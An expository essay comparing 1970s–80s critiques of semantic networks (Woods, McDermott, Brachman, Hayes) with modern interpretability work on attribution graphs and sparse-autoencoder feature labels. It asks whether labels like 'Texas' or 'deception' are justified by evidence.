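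Brachman added the fifth level, the epistemological one, because network builders kept relying on concepts, roles and inheritance, which are more specific than logical operators but don't belong to any one subject such as selling or medicine. Brachman and Schmolze (1985), in *An Overview of the KL-ONE Knowledge Representation System*, recall that most existing notations mixed structures from two or more levels. One can compare two networks that each stay on one level, and test whether they are adequate for it. If a single network mixes memory pointers, logical relations and English verbs, it is hard even to explain what the program that reads it should do.

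Brachman devised his levels for semantic networks, but they also separate two readings of the Dallas diagram. The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" is close to the implementational level when read as an estimated effect, while the "is in" that a reader supplies belongs to the conceptual or linguistic level.

### The many meanings of IS-A

IS-A looks like the one link that ought to be safe. Brachman's 1983 paper separated its uses into links between two kinds of thing and links between an individual and a kind. Weida's elephant Clyde illustrates the difference:

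ELEPHANT — IS-A → ANIMAL

CLYDE — IS-A → ELEPHANT

In logical notation these come out quite differently:

∀x (Elephant(x) → Animal(x))

Elephant(Clyde)

A program can follow the links from Clyde to "animal" and correctly conclude that Clyde is an animal. But if someone adds a link with the same label to say that the elephant is a species, the program will also conclude that Clyde is a species. The new link describes the kind as a whole, but nothing in the diagram prevents Clyde from inheriting that description.

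Links between kinds vary as well. "A triangle is a polygon" is true by definition. "The canaries in this shop are birds for sale" may be true of every canary there today but false tomorrow. "Birds fly" has exceptions. Schubert used an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to show why the first two cases need separate treatment. The class of human beings may be the same as the class of featherless bipeds, but the *property* of being human is not the property of being a featherless biped. This is Frege's point about the morning star applied to kinds, and a link that only records which class contains which can't express the difference.

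Schubert disliked ISA for another reason. "Edmonton is a city" has one subject and one predicate, but a link has to connect two things, so network builders invented a relation, ISA, between Edmonton and the concept of a city. Schubert called this "Procrustean" and could see no clear benefit in it.

As a remedy, *What is-a is and isn't* proposed breaking IS-A into its semantic parts and building the notation from them. A designer would then have to choose separately, for example, whether a link asserts anything and whether it covers every instance or only typical ones. Woods's later tags follow much the same plan.

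In 1985 Brachman turned to the exceptions in "I Lied about the Trees". The title comes from a riddle about something big and grey that has a trunk and lives in the trees. The answer is an elephant, and the teller lied about the trees. Inheritance in many networks worked the same way. An ostrich was a bird, except that it can't fly. But if a program allows exceptions to everything, its notation also lets someone enter a stone as an elephant, except that it has no trunk, no legs and no life.

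A program with only cancellable properties also can't define anything. If triangles have three sides only by default, the program can accept a four-sided triangle as an exception. It can't recognize a triangle by counting its sides either, because having three sides is no longer required. Brachman concluded that a network needs strict definitions as well as defaults.

Nobody knows how to define some concepts, such as dogs and lemons. Brachman and Schmolze treated these as "primitive" concepts, listing conditions that every instance must meet without claiming that those conditions are sufficient. A cat, for example, must be a mammal. A program can then infer "mammal" from "cat", but someone else has to tell it that an animal is a cat, which seems a reasonable compromise.

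### Hayes and the case for logic

Patrick Hayes, a British computer scientist, thought these problems already had a solution. In "The Logic of Frames" (1979) he examined the frame, which Marvin Minsky had introduced as "a data-structure for representing a stereotyped situation". A frame for a child's birthday party has slots for details such as the guests and the cake, with likely fillers already in place. Weida found that by 1991 frames and semantic networks were no longer clearly distinct.

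Hayes translated frames into first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not". If a frame C has slots R₁ to Rₙ, then belonging to C implies having something in each slot:

C(x) → ∃y₁ R₁(x, y₁) ∧ … ∧ ∃yₙ Rₙ(x, yₙ)

Some programs also reversed the implication and concluded that anything with the right fillers belongs to C. Weida calls this the criteriality inference. In one of his examples it is sound, because whoever is human and female is a woman. In another it is only a guess, because someone with a doctorate and a private office is plausibly a professor but could be a research associate. The frame looks the same in both cases, but anyone translating it into logic has to either include the reverse implication or omit it.

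Hayes's argument had two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is that a notation needs a semantic theory, by which he meant a general account of how its expressions constrain what the world could be like. Logic has had one since Alfred Tarski's work in the 1930s. An *interpretation* consists of a set of things, and it assigns a member of the set to every name, a subset to every one-place predicate and a set of pairs to every two-place relation. Fixed rules then determine which sentences are true in that interpretation. Anyone who gives such rules for a semantic network must decide whether the black telephone example is a description or a claim about all telephones, because each needs different rules.

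Hayes also claimed that, once frames are given a semantics, most of what they express turns out to be part of first-order logic in another layout. This became the slogan that semantic networks are mere "notational variants" of predicate calculus (another name for first-order logic). One could accept the demand for a semantics and still reject the slogan.

In *Distinctions and Confusions*, Israel and Brachman (1981) wrote that people should be clear about what predicate calculus is before giving up semantic networks for logic. As Weida explains their view, a formalism includes a language, a calculus for deriving one expression from another, and an implementation. They asked what a person embraces in accepting the standard formalism, and answered, "Darned if we know". Even if two notations have identical truth conditions, it matters to someone building a program whether "canary" is stored next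 to "bird" or both are in a list with ten thousand other formulas.

They also thought that prototypes, such as the typical elephant, are not easily translated into standard logic, though they admitted that prototypes have difficulties of their own. They asked for an open mind and for alternatives to *classical* logic, but those alternatives still had to have a formal semantics, so they were not defending diagrams that readers could interpret however they liked. Brachman and Israel (1984) repeated the plea for an open mind in *Some Remarks on the Semantics of Representation Languages*.

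Weida reports that Woods had a different reason to resist the slogan. An arch in a child's set of blocks consists of two uprights and a lintel. The concept "arch" could correspond to a predicate of three blocks in the right arrangement, of the arch as one object, or of a situation that contains an arch. Woods thought that the concept ties these predicates together and so is more than any one of them. A logician could reply by writing down all three predicates and the axioms connecting them. That would reproduce the concept's content, but not the single place in memory where a program finds it.

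The logicians were clearly right to reject one common objection to logic, which was that early theorem provers searched blindly and took far too long. Schubert pointed out that writing knowledge in logic does not commit anyone to a particular way of reasoning with it, so a program can apply any shortcuts and plausible guesses to logical formulas.

### Schubert's extensions and KL-ONE

Schubert himself set out to give networks the full range of logic. He allowed a predicate to take any number of arguments, added quantifiers, and provided for belief and for statements about what would have happened. His treatment of "not" shows why this took some care. Most networks could deny a single fact, such as "Rex bit the man", and could hold many facts at once. With only those two abilities one can't store "Rex or Fido bit the man". Logic gets "or" from "not" and "and" like this:

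p ∨ q = ¬(¬p ∧ ¬q)

The outer "not" applies to a whole combination of propositions, and the usual devices, such as crossing out one link, could not negate a whole combination. Schubert gave no formal semantics for his networks, but he matched them so closely to logical notation that anyone could see how to supply one.

Shapiro's *Path-Based and Node-Based Inference in Semantic Networks* made the inferences explicit instead. In his path-based rules, a designer specifies which path between two nodes justifies adding a new link between them. For example, a rule could state that a "member" link followed by any number of "subset" links yields another "member" link. That rule supports the inference that Clyde is an animal, but not that he is a species, unless someone has mislabelled the links. Node-based rules match a whole pattern of nodes and build a new structure from it.

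KL-ONE, the system that Brachman and Woods worked on, went furthest in addressing the complaints. Brachman and Schmolze emphasize that its labels were only for the user's convenience and had no significance to any KL-ONE function. The system also separated describing from asserting. A user could build the description "a man from Betelgeuse" out of "man" and "Betelgeuse" without claiming that any such man exists. To make a claim, the user had to assert, for example, that the person giving the talk is a man from Betelgeuse.

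Its most useful inference was classification. One description *subsumes* another if every instance of the second must also be an instance of the first. Suppose that a user defines two concepts, and that someone has already replaced all the names:

G7 = a G3 with exactly three G4s

G9 = a G3 with at most four G4s

Whatever has exactly three of something has at most four of it, so G9 subsumes G7. A KL-ONE classifier can work this out from the definitions and put G7 below G9 in the hierarchy without anyone drawing the link. Because subsumption has a meaning independent of the program, the classifier can be right or wrong about it. Brachman and Schmolze contrast this with many other networks, "whose only semantics is 'what the interpreter does'". In those networks, a mistake by the program would change what the network meant.

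This partly answers McDermott. The inference about G7 is as good as it was before the renaming, so it did not depend on suggestive words. But it would work equally well whether G3 and G4 stood for polygons and sides or for stools and legs.

Sowa traces description logics, a family of formal languages for defining concepts, to Woods's 1975 proposals by way of KL-ONE. Modern versions use Tarski's interpretations directly. C subsumes D if, in every interpretation, the set for D lies inside the set for C. *Living with CLASSIC* (Brachman, McGuinness and colleagues, 1991) describes one successor to KL-ONE, which combined defined concepts with facts about individuals. The Web Ontology Language, a 2004 standard for putting definitions on web pages, also descends from this work.

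The gain in precision brought a tradeoff between how much a language could express and how fast a program could reason with it. Brachman and Hector Levesque found in 1984 that adding one operator to a small description language can turn subsumption from a test that a program can always do quickly into one with no known fast method. They argued for keeping such languages weak. In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, Doyle and Patil (1991) replied that the restrictions left systems too weak to be generally useful, and that worst-case speed was a poor measure of a system's value. By then both sides knew exactly what the links meant, and they disagreed about how much expressive power to give up for speed.

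### What formal semantics left open

Formal semantics could distinguish a description from an assertion, "every" from "some", and one meaning of IS-A from another. It thus dealt with a good part of Woods's and Brachman's complaints, but much less of McDermott's.

If IS-A in the happiness network means inclusion, then every G1072 is a G1073. This statement has clear truth conditions, but it is true whether G1072 and G1073 stand for whales and mammals or for oaks and trees. Adding more facts narrows the choice of interpretations, but can't narrow it to one. If an interpretation makes all the facts true, we can replace the things in it with other things, keep the same pattern of sets and pairs, and the facts will still be true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later based a well-known argument about language in general on this.

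Israel, in *On Formal Versus Commonsense Semantics*, separates "pure mathematical semantics" from "real semantics", though he did not want a sharp line between them. Mathematical semantics specifies what follows from a set of sentences under every interpretation, but it does not pick out the interpretation on which G3 means polygons. The builder of a semantic network can stipulate that interpretation, and then has to make the program behave accordingly. Nobody stipulated meanings for the units of a trained neural network, so a researcher who calls a feature "Texas" needs evidence for the label.

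The meaning of a link constrains the structure of a network, so the structure does provide some evidence of the meaning. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, use such constraints to distinguish a semantic net from a graph. A graph is a data structure and can contain any loops, but a net that describes families can't have a loop in its parent links, because nobody is their own ancestor. Someone who found a renamed network without such loops could rule out "sibling" as the meaning of its links, but the links might still mean "is a parent of", "is heavier than" or "happened before".

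In 1984 the psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird, Douglas Herrmann and Roger Chaffin raised the same objection to networks as theories of human memory. Their paper, "Only Connections", argued that such theories explain how words relate to other words, as "canary" relates to "bird", but not how words relate to the world. They used the term "symbolic fallacy" for the assumption that relations between words could substitute for relations between words and the world. Quillian's dictionary network is a clear example of this fallacy.

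They connected this to how people understand sentences. After reading that a fish attacked a swimmer, people recall the sentence better when given the cue "shark" than the cue "fish", although "fish" is the word they read. A network links "fish" to both "shark" and "goldfish", so the reader has to think about what could attack a swimmer to choose between them. Johnson-Laird used a similar example, about a relation, in his work on mental models. If Ann is on Bob's right and Bob is on Carol's right, then Ann is on Carol's right, provided that they are sitting along one side of a table. The inference can fail around a small circular table, so it would be a mistake to label the link for "on the right of" as always transitive.

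A defender of networks could add rules about attacks and seating plans, but the three psychologists complained that network theories were flexible enough to fit almost any finding. Their objection is strongest against the idea that a network *is* the meaning of its words. It is weaker against a network that is part of a system with eyes and hands, like the snow-measuring robot Woods imagined, where something besides the links connects the symbols to things.

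Even a network with well-defined links and a settled connection to the world depends on its designer's choice of what to put in it. Davis and colleagues call the results of such choices ontological commitments, though they concede the phrase may be imprecise, since they mean ways of viewing the world more than claims about what exists. They compare two medical programs, MYCIN, which represented medicine as rules connecting symptoms to diseases, and INTERNIST, which used frames, leading its designers to think of typical cases to match against a patient. INTERNIST's designers then chose to build prototypes of diseases and group them by organ. Finally, they had to choose which conditions counted as diseases, and Davis and colleagues mention alcoholism, homosexuality and chronic fatigue syndrome as examples of how much that choice can matter. A formal semantics would work equally well with or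 without these conditions on the list.

McDermott also came to doubt the logical programme, which he had once supported. Two years after his paper on wishful mnemonics, he argued that a notation needs a systematic account of what it denotes, and Reichgelt (1987) lists him with Hayes and John McCarthy among the "logicists" whom McDermott later attacked. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) said that McDermott reminded him of disillusioned Communists and defrocked priests, but was too reasonable to be quite like them.

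The logicists hoped to express everyday knowledge in logic first and worry about programs later. Hayes had begun to do this for ordinary physical objects and liquids. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott argued that the plan wrongly assumes that most reasoning is deduction, or close to it. A doctor diagnosing a disease, for example, looks for a good explanation of the symptoms, but the disease doesn't follow logically from them.

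Attempts to extend logic to cover such reasoning had run into trouble, as Steve Hanks and McDermott had shown with a small example. Someone loads a gun, waits a while, and fires it at Fred. The logic includes the default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. If the gun stays loaded during the wait, Fred dies. But the logic also allows the gun to somehow come unloaded, in which case Fred lives. Each outcome breaks the default once, and the logic gave no reason to prefer the first. Although all of its symbols had a precise semantics, the conclusion any person would draw, that Fred dies, did not follow from the logic.

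Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott's criticisms. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, called the critique valuable but "somewhat superficial". McCarthy (1986), in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought Hayes's physics was on the wrong track, though he objected to the particular way Hayes divided up space and time.

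McDermott was unhappy with his conclusion. Logic was supposed to let researchers state what a program knows without describing how the program works, and he saw nothing to replace it. He could only write programs and see how they used their symbols, which is also how he had wanted people to judge G0034.

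## The case that the old objections return

McDermott complained about names that programmers gave their own code. His complaint also applies to trained networks, because researchers name the units of those networks too. Most people who look at the Dallas diagram see only the names.

No single author seems to have argued step by step from the critics of semantic networks to features and circuits. One can put the argument together like this:

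1. Interpretability researchers explain what a model does by drawing a graph with labelled nodes and edges.
2. The labels come from readers, who choose a word for each feature.
3. The rules for building the graph do not fix what the labels and edges mean.
4. So the explanation borrows its meaning from the reader's own understanding of the words.

The first two premises come from the researchers who build the graphs. The third applies Woods's complaint to a new kind of diagram. None of the modern critics discussed below applies it this way or draws the conclusion.

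Someone could avoid the first premise by publishing only a graph of numbered features, but that would not be the kind of explanation people want. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that explaining a network through features means explaining it through representations, by which they mean internal parts whose function is to carry information about something outside the system. For example, "Claude got to Austin by way of Texas" is a claim about the state of Texas as well as about activations.

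On the second premise, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the Dallas study, that they did much of the interpretation by hand. They sometimes started from labels suggested by a program, but generally found human labels more reliable. They also grouped the features themselves, because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. In one prompt, a model has to complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers grouped them because, for this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D. They called the group "Digital", but "starts with D" would have described its role at least as well.

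The reader can also be a language model. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a method that gives a model the feature descriptions and has it group the features. This saves a lot of work, but the word "Texas" still comes from outside the graph, in this case from a model that learned it from human writing.

The third premise depends on how researchers compute the edges. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t as

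A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection in the stand-in model. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. The formula is the same for every pair of features, whether a reader would describe the connection as "is in" or "has as its capital", and labels don't appear in it. One could change "Texas" to "Ohio" throughout the diagram without changing a single number.

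### Renaming the Dallas graph

To apply McDermott's renaming test here, suppose we call the "Texas" features F1, the "say a capital" features F2 and the "say Austin" features F3. The "Dallas" and "capital" features can be F4 and F5. The diagram becomes:

F4 → F1 → F3

F5 → F2 → F3

Much stays the same. F1 is active on the same passages, and every edge keeps its strength and sign. Turning F1 down in the real model still has the same effect on the probability of "Austin". The computation also keeps its shape, since F4 still acts on F3 through something in between, and F3 still depends on two paths.

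But the diagram no longer shows that F1 is about Texas. We also lose the "is in" between Dallas and Texas, and any reason to think that F5 is about seats of government rather than the word "capital" in all its senses. We can say only that F4 raised F1, and that F1 and F2 raised F3, not that the model worked out which state Dallas is in and then recalled that state's capital.

The old objections apply more strongly to some labels than to others. "Say Austin" nearly describes an effect, because one can define it as "raises the probability of the word Austin" and measure that. "Texas" has no such definition. Ameisen and colleagues found that features tied to particular words in the input or output were the easiest to label, while those in the middle layers were more abstract and took more work. The middle layers are also where the Dallas diagram looks most like reasoning.

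F1 fares better than McDermott's renamed HAPPINESS node, because anyone who reads the passages that activate it will probably think of Texas within a minute. But they will be drawing on their own knowledge, and other labels may also fit. If the passages mention Houston, oil and the Alamo, F1 might stand for the state, for places in the state, or for words that tend to appear near "Texas" in print.

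Philosophers have also long asked what makes a mental representation stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues distinguish the *vehicle*, the internal item, from the *content*, what it stands for. In these terms, renaming leaves the vehicles of the Dallas graph unchanged but removes their content. Theories differ over which factors determine content: what activates the vehicle, what the vehicle causes, the examples the model was trained on, or how the vehicle relates to other vehicles.

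### The old complaints in new diagrams

Woods's complaint about links applies to the boxes in these diagrams as well as to the arrows. The diagrams use the same kind of box for a place ("Texas"), a relation between a city and a state ("capital"), and something the model is about to do ("say Austin"). *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes researchers checking dozens of variations of a context to decide whether a feature encodes content such as "France", a relation such as "capital-of", or a pattern such as "says X".

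Brachman complained that people mixed levels of description in one notation, and the word "feature" now invites the same confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things it can refer to, including a single neuron, a direction in the activations, an entry in an SAE's dictionary and a node in a circuit. Williams and colleagues add that people use "feature" for the content represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge itself. A sentence like "the model has a Texas feature" can therefore be a claim about a dictionary entry or about what the model represents, and these claims need quite different evidence.

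Davis and colleagues observed that the designers of medical programs had to decide what counted as a disease. A researcher who trains an SAE makes a similar decision, perhaps without noticing, when choosing the size of its dictionary. A larger dictionary may divide one feature into several, which researchers call feature splitting. Williams and colleagues don't think this has to be a fault. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true way to divide an animal, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on the purpose. That seems right, but it weakens the idea that researchers are finding a symbolic network that already existed as one definite set of pieces.

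Labels can also fail to tell nodes apart. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) objects that many different features can receive the same explanation. If a dozen features are all labeled "Texas", numbering them would restore a difference the labels hid.

Woods also wanted a network to be able to store a proposition without asserting it. The "Texas" features would presumably be active whether a prompt contains a statement that Dallas is in Texas, a denial of it or a question about it. Talk of "features" also tends to obscure whether a model represents things, properties or whole facts, a point that Williams and colleagues take from the philosopher David Chalmers. Johnson-Laird complained that networks connect words only to other words. A similar complaint clearly applies to features in a language model, since the passages used to label them are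 also text.

### Mitchell, the critics of labels, and Hendrycks and Hiscott

Mitchell makes the clearest connection to the 1970s, but applies McDermott's "wishful mnemonics" to the way people talk about whole systems. IBM said its Watson program could "read" medical texts, and a DeepMind researcher said its Go program AlphaGo "thought" it would win. Mitchell also objects to naming benchmarks after the skills they are meant to measure. A program can do well on a test of "reading comprehension" by exploiting shortcuts in the questions, and journalists then report that machines read better than people. Mitchell thinks such words affect how experts think too, even if experts intend them only as shorthand. Mitchell does not discuss features, but the argument extends quite easily to a feature called "deception".

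Other critics discuss the labels directly. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, on a website that assesses interpretability claims, uses "deception" as an example. A feature usually gets this label because it is active on texts that people consider deceptive. The label suggests that the model has a concept of deception, but the feature might be responding to formal language combined with negation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adds that the features in prominent demonstrations may not be typical. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) proposes describing a feature by its effects on the output as well as by the inputs that activate it.

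Some researchers who use labels concede part of this. Lindsey and colleagues call their labels "very rough interpretations", and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper about how AI agents use tools, treats its labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. These cautions are sensible, but they tend to be left out when someone copies a diagram into a slide.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay on the website AI Frontiers, attacks the whole programme of explaining networks through their small parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare an AI model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They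 also list a series of methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed.

The argument from size differs from Woods's, because a graph could have clear labels and still omit most of what the model does, or include everything and have labels that nobody can interpret. It is also stronger against a complete diagram of a model than against the Dallas graph, which covers one prompt. In reply to the charge of reductionism, Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that studying them does not require treating the smallest parts as the most important.

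Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty. McDermott's test applies to these patterns just as much. If we rename the honesty pattern G0034, we still need evidence that it has to do with honesty and not, say, with sounding confident.

They mention "good old fashioned artificial intelligence" and class its researchers as "neats", people who like tidy theories, but they do not mention Woods, McDermott or Brachman. This omission is unsurprising, because the field tends to overlook older work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) begins its history of language-model interpretability with studies from 2016, and records complaints that newcomers were ignoring work from the previous five years.

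### Labels as hypotheses

A researcher can accept the first three premises and reply that a label is a hypothesis. McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" allows for this reply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes falsifiability in its definition of the field, so evidence must be able to refute the field's explanations. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

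For the reply to work, the test has to use evidence beyond the passages that suggested the label. If someone calls F1 "Texas" because the passages that activate it most strongly are about Texas, then finding that it is active on those passages does not confirm the label, as Mechanistic Validity points out. Checking whether F1 stays inactive on passages about Oklahoma would be more informative. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) recommends routinely comparing automatic scores for labels with scores from randomized networks, because a high score does not guarantee that researchers have found something the model learned and uses.

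The label should also predict something that a rival label would not. The label "the answer is Austin" would explain F1's role in the Dallas graph as well as "Texas" does. Replacing F1 with the corresponding features from a prompt about Oakland would not distinguish these two kinds of label, because if the model then answered "Sacramento", the new features could equally well mean "California" or "the answer is Sacramento". A better test would be to ask for the *largest* city in the state containing Dallas. If F1 means "Texas", it should help to produce "Houston".

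The test must also be able to fail. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their way of intervening guarantees that some effects on other features will agree with the graph, so they give most weight to the effects on the model's output.

If "Texas" passes tests like these, the fourth step of the argument is still true but does little to undermine the interpretation. The explanation relies on the reader's knowledge of Texas, but that knowledge has led to correct predictions about the model that nobody could have made from the name F1. If the label never improves anyone's predictions, McDermott was right and the name F1 would work just as well.

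### Five questions

Whether the old objections undermine the new diagrams depends on how one answers these questions:

1. **What fixes a node's label?** A probe or a set of passages may show that a feature goes together with Texas. The label needs more than that if it is supposed to describe what the model represents.
2. **Are the nodes fixed units?** If another dictionary divides the same activations differently, "Texas" may name a product of the method more than a part of the model.
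3. **What does an edge assert?** A measured effect of one feature on another is a much smaller claim than "Dallas is in Texas".
4. **Do stored facts behave as separate links?** In a semantic network, one can redirect a single link and let the program infer what follows. If changing one fact in a neural network leaves related answers as they were, or damages unrelated ones, the picture of stored links is misleading.
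5. **Can features carry propositions?** A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" does not distinguish a dog that bit a man from a man who bit a dog, or a statement that it happened from a denial.

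## Two cases that the objections miss their target

All five questions are about researchers' diagrams, which the model does not depend on. Quillian's network did nothing until a program searched it, and that program determined what the links meant. In Claude, the activations that researchers labelled "Texas" were raising the probability of "Austin" before anyone looked at them. If the researchers had labelled them "Ohio" by mistake, Claude would have given the same answer. One can therefore reply that the labels only describe the model, and that the old objections can show at most that the description is poor.

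Lewis Smith argues more radically that the model may not contain a network of symbols at all, in which case it can't have the faults of one. But anyone who accepts this argument will find it hard to keep defending the labels.

### What the activations do

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a model would contain anything worth labelling. Training penalises a model for predicting the next word badly, so it learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions. They compare this with the philosopher John Dewey's view that ideas are tested by their consequences. They don't mention Woods or McDermott, but their account suggests a reply to McDermott in particular. A programmer could put a HAPPINESS node in a network just because the word sounded good, whereas on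 this account Claude learned its Golden Gate feature in training because the distinction improved its predictions.

That argument is about distinctions the model has learned, which may not be the features an SAE finds. In a footnote, Beckmann and Queloz list several ways SAEs go wrong, such as finding features that capture mere statistical artefacts. So researchers still have to check that the model uses a given feature.

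Anthropic's researchers checked the Golden Gate feature in three ways. It was *sensitive* to the bridge, responding to phrases like "the coloured bridge in SF", mentions in other languages and even pictures. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, could have done the same, but this one was also *specific*, reaching its highest activations only when the input was about the Golden Gate Bridge. Finally, the feature had *effects* on Claude's answers. When someone asked the steered Claude for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered, "The Golden Gate Bridge itself."

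The McDonald's answer is less informative than it looks, because any direction that makes the model say "Golden Gate Bridge" would produce it. The Othello model provides better evidence. Beckmann and Queloz introduce it with a thought experiment by the researcher Kenneth Li. A crow outside your window hears you call out the moves in many games of Othello but can't see the board. One day it starts calling out legal moves itself. On its perch you find seeds laid out like the pieces in the current game. You rearrange a few of them, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position.

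Researchers did much the same thing to the model. Once their probes could read the board, they edited the activations so that, for example, one of the player's stones disappeared, and the model chose moves that fitted the altered board. The edits changed which other squares the model treated as legal moves, in the way the rules of Othello require, so they did more than make the model repeat a label.

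### From what a state does to what it is about

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the steps it takes to compute an output. They call a researcher's account "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's. An account that only gets the outputs right is behaviourally faithful. A table listing each American city with its state capital would correctly predict that Claude answers "Austin" for Dallas, but it would be the wrong explanation of that answer if Claude first identifies Dallas's state as Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas.

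This gives the Dallas diagram something to be right or wrong about. However, the renamed diagram, with F1 in place of "Texas", matches the model's steps equally well, because what has to match is the activations. To connect F1 with Texas, one needs an account of representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take theirs from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who sets three conditions for activations h to represent a property Z of the input:

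- **Information.** The activations correlate with Z, so that the mutual information I(h; Z) is high enough for a probe to predict Z from h.
- **Use.** If researchers remove the information about Z from h, the model gets worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** If researchers take activations from an input that has Z and insert them while the model processes an input that lacks it, the model becomes more likely to treat that input as having Z.

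The misrepresentation condition allows for error, which was the difficulty with Woods's robot and its salt. By Harding's standard, a state represents Texas only if the model can also be in that state when the text is about somewhere else, and make a mistake as a result.

Woods, who advocated procedural semantics, would probably have liked this approach, because the weights leading into a feature amount to a procedure for recognizing instances, and the model actually runs that procedure.

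But more than one Z can satisfy the three conditions. The Othello model learned from strings such as "E3, D3, C5". The same strings could record a dispute between two farmers whose fields change hands according to the rules of Othello. A model trained on that record would have the same weights and respond the same way to every intervention. It seems reasonable to say that the model's states are about Othello because the strings came from Othello games, but no experiment on the activations would reveal where the strings came from.

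Williams and colleagues mention theories that make content depend on a structural match between what happens inside a system and some domain outside it. On such a theory, the Othello model might represent a pattern that board games and farmers could share, and there would be no further fact to discover about what it represents.

This ambiguity is harmless for the Othello model, since anyone who wants to predict its moves needs only the pattern. It matters more for a feature called "deception", which might be active when the model is about to mislead someone or when it is reading a story in which one character misleads another. Experiments can distinguish these cases only if researchers have thought of both.

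A wrong label leaves the model unchanged, but it can still mislead the researcher, which was McDermott's worry. Beckmann and Queloz mention that people can turn features off to make a model safer. Someone who turns off a mislabelled feature changes the model in a way they did not intend.

Pointing out that the network uses its features answers the objection that the nodes do nothing, but even a tested label may not settle what a feature is about.

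### Smith's doubts about features

The reply so far assumes that a model's knowledge comes in pieces that can be labelled. Beckmann and Queloz report findings that make this less obvious. To add 36 and 59, Claude runs several rough methods at once. One puts the sum at around 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and a third that it ends in 95, which together give 95. Even a model's representation of the Othello board seems to depend on a patchwork of local rules, such as one that applies only when A4 has just been played and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state.

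Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* in a personal capacity. Smith accepts the weak linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong one, under which "all (or the vast majority of)" a network's features are directions. Much SAE research also assumes that directions are monosemantic, meaning that each has one meaning a person can understand without looking at the rest of the model.

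If the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity are both true, a long enough list of features completely describes the model. Some researchers have proposed making such a list and checking whether anything on it is dangerous. Smith thinks this plan makes sense only if both assumptions hold.

Lack of space does not rule out the strong hypothesis. Suppose a model has m features, of which at most k are active at a time. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, cite classical results that a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to store them if the decoding can be non-linear. With ten features active out of a million, k log(m/k) is only about 115. They also distinguish two claims that are often conflated, that features are *stored* linearly and that they can be *read out* linearly. A model might therefore store a feature as a direction that no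 linear probe could recover. The capacity to store a million features is also not evidence that a model computes with that many.

Smith's first difficulty with monosemanticity is deciding what counts as one meaning. "Dog" could be a simple meaning or a compound of all the breeds, and it isn't clear whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complicated. Loop counters raise a more interesting difficulty. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter to keep track. The counter has an obvious function, but it doesn't correspond to anything the user typed or the program prints. Someone who collected the inputs for which the counter reaches a high value would probably not guess what it was for. Smith sees no reason why a language model couldn't contain variables like this.

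Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar case, a small network trained to add numbers and start again from zero on reaching 113, so that 55 + 71 comes to 13. The network converts each number into an angle and combines the sines and cosines of the two angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The cosine of an angle has a definite role in this method. But the numbers that make the cosine largest would look like a scattered list, and nobody could sensibly label the cosine without first working out the method.

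Smith found a milder version of the problem when using SAEs on small language models from the Pythia family. Some features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but the passages that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. A researcher who labelled the features from those passages would have missed their role in the circuit. Smith adapts Wittgenstein to conclude that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and sees no reason to expect this use to be the same everywhere.

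### How does the feature understand the concept?

Suppose we ask how a model recognizes Arabic, and someone answers that it has an Arabic feature. Smith grants that we learn something from this answer about how the model stores the information. But a feature that detects letters of the Arabic alphabet works differently from one that is also sensitive to Arabic grammar, and the answer fits both. We still have to explain how the feature works, which is the hard part.

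If we say that the model *understands* a concept by activating a feature for it, we have to explain what makes the feature understand the concept. We could say that it has a smaller feature inside it, but then we would have to explain the smaller one too, and so on. This regress is the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining how a person sees by supposing that a little person inside the head looks at a screen.

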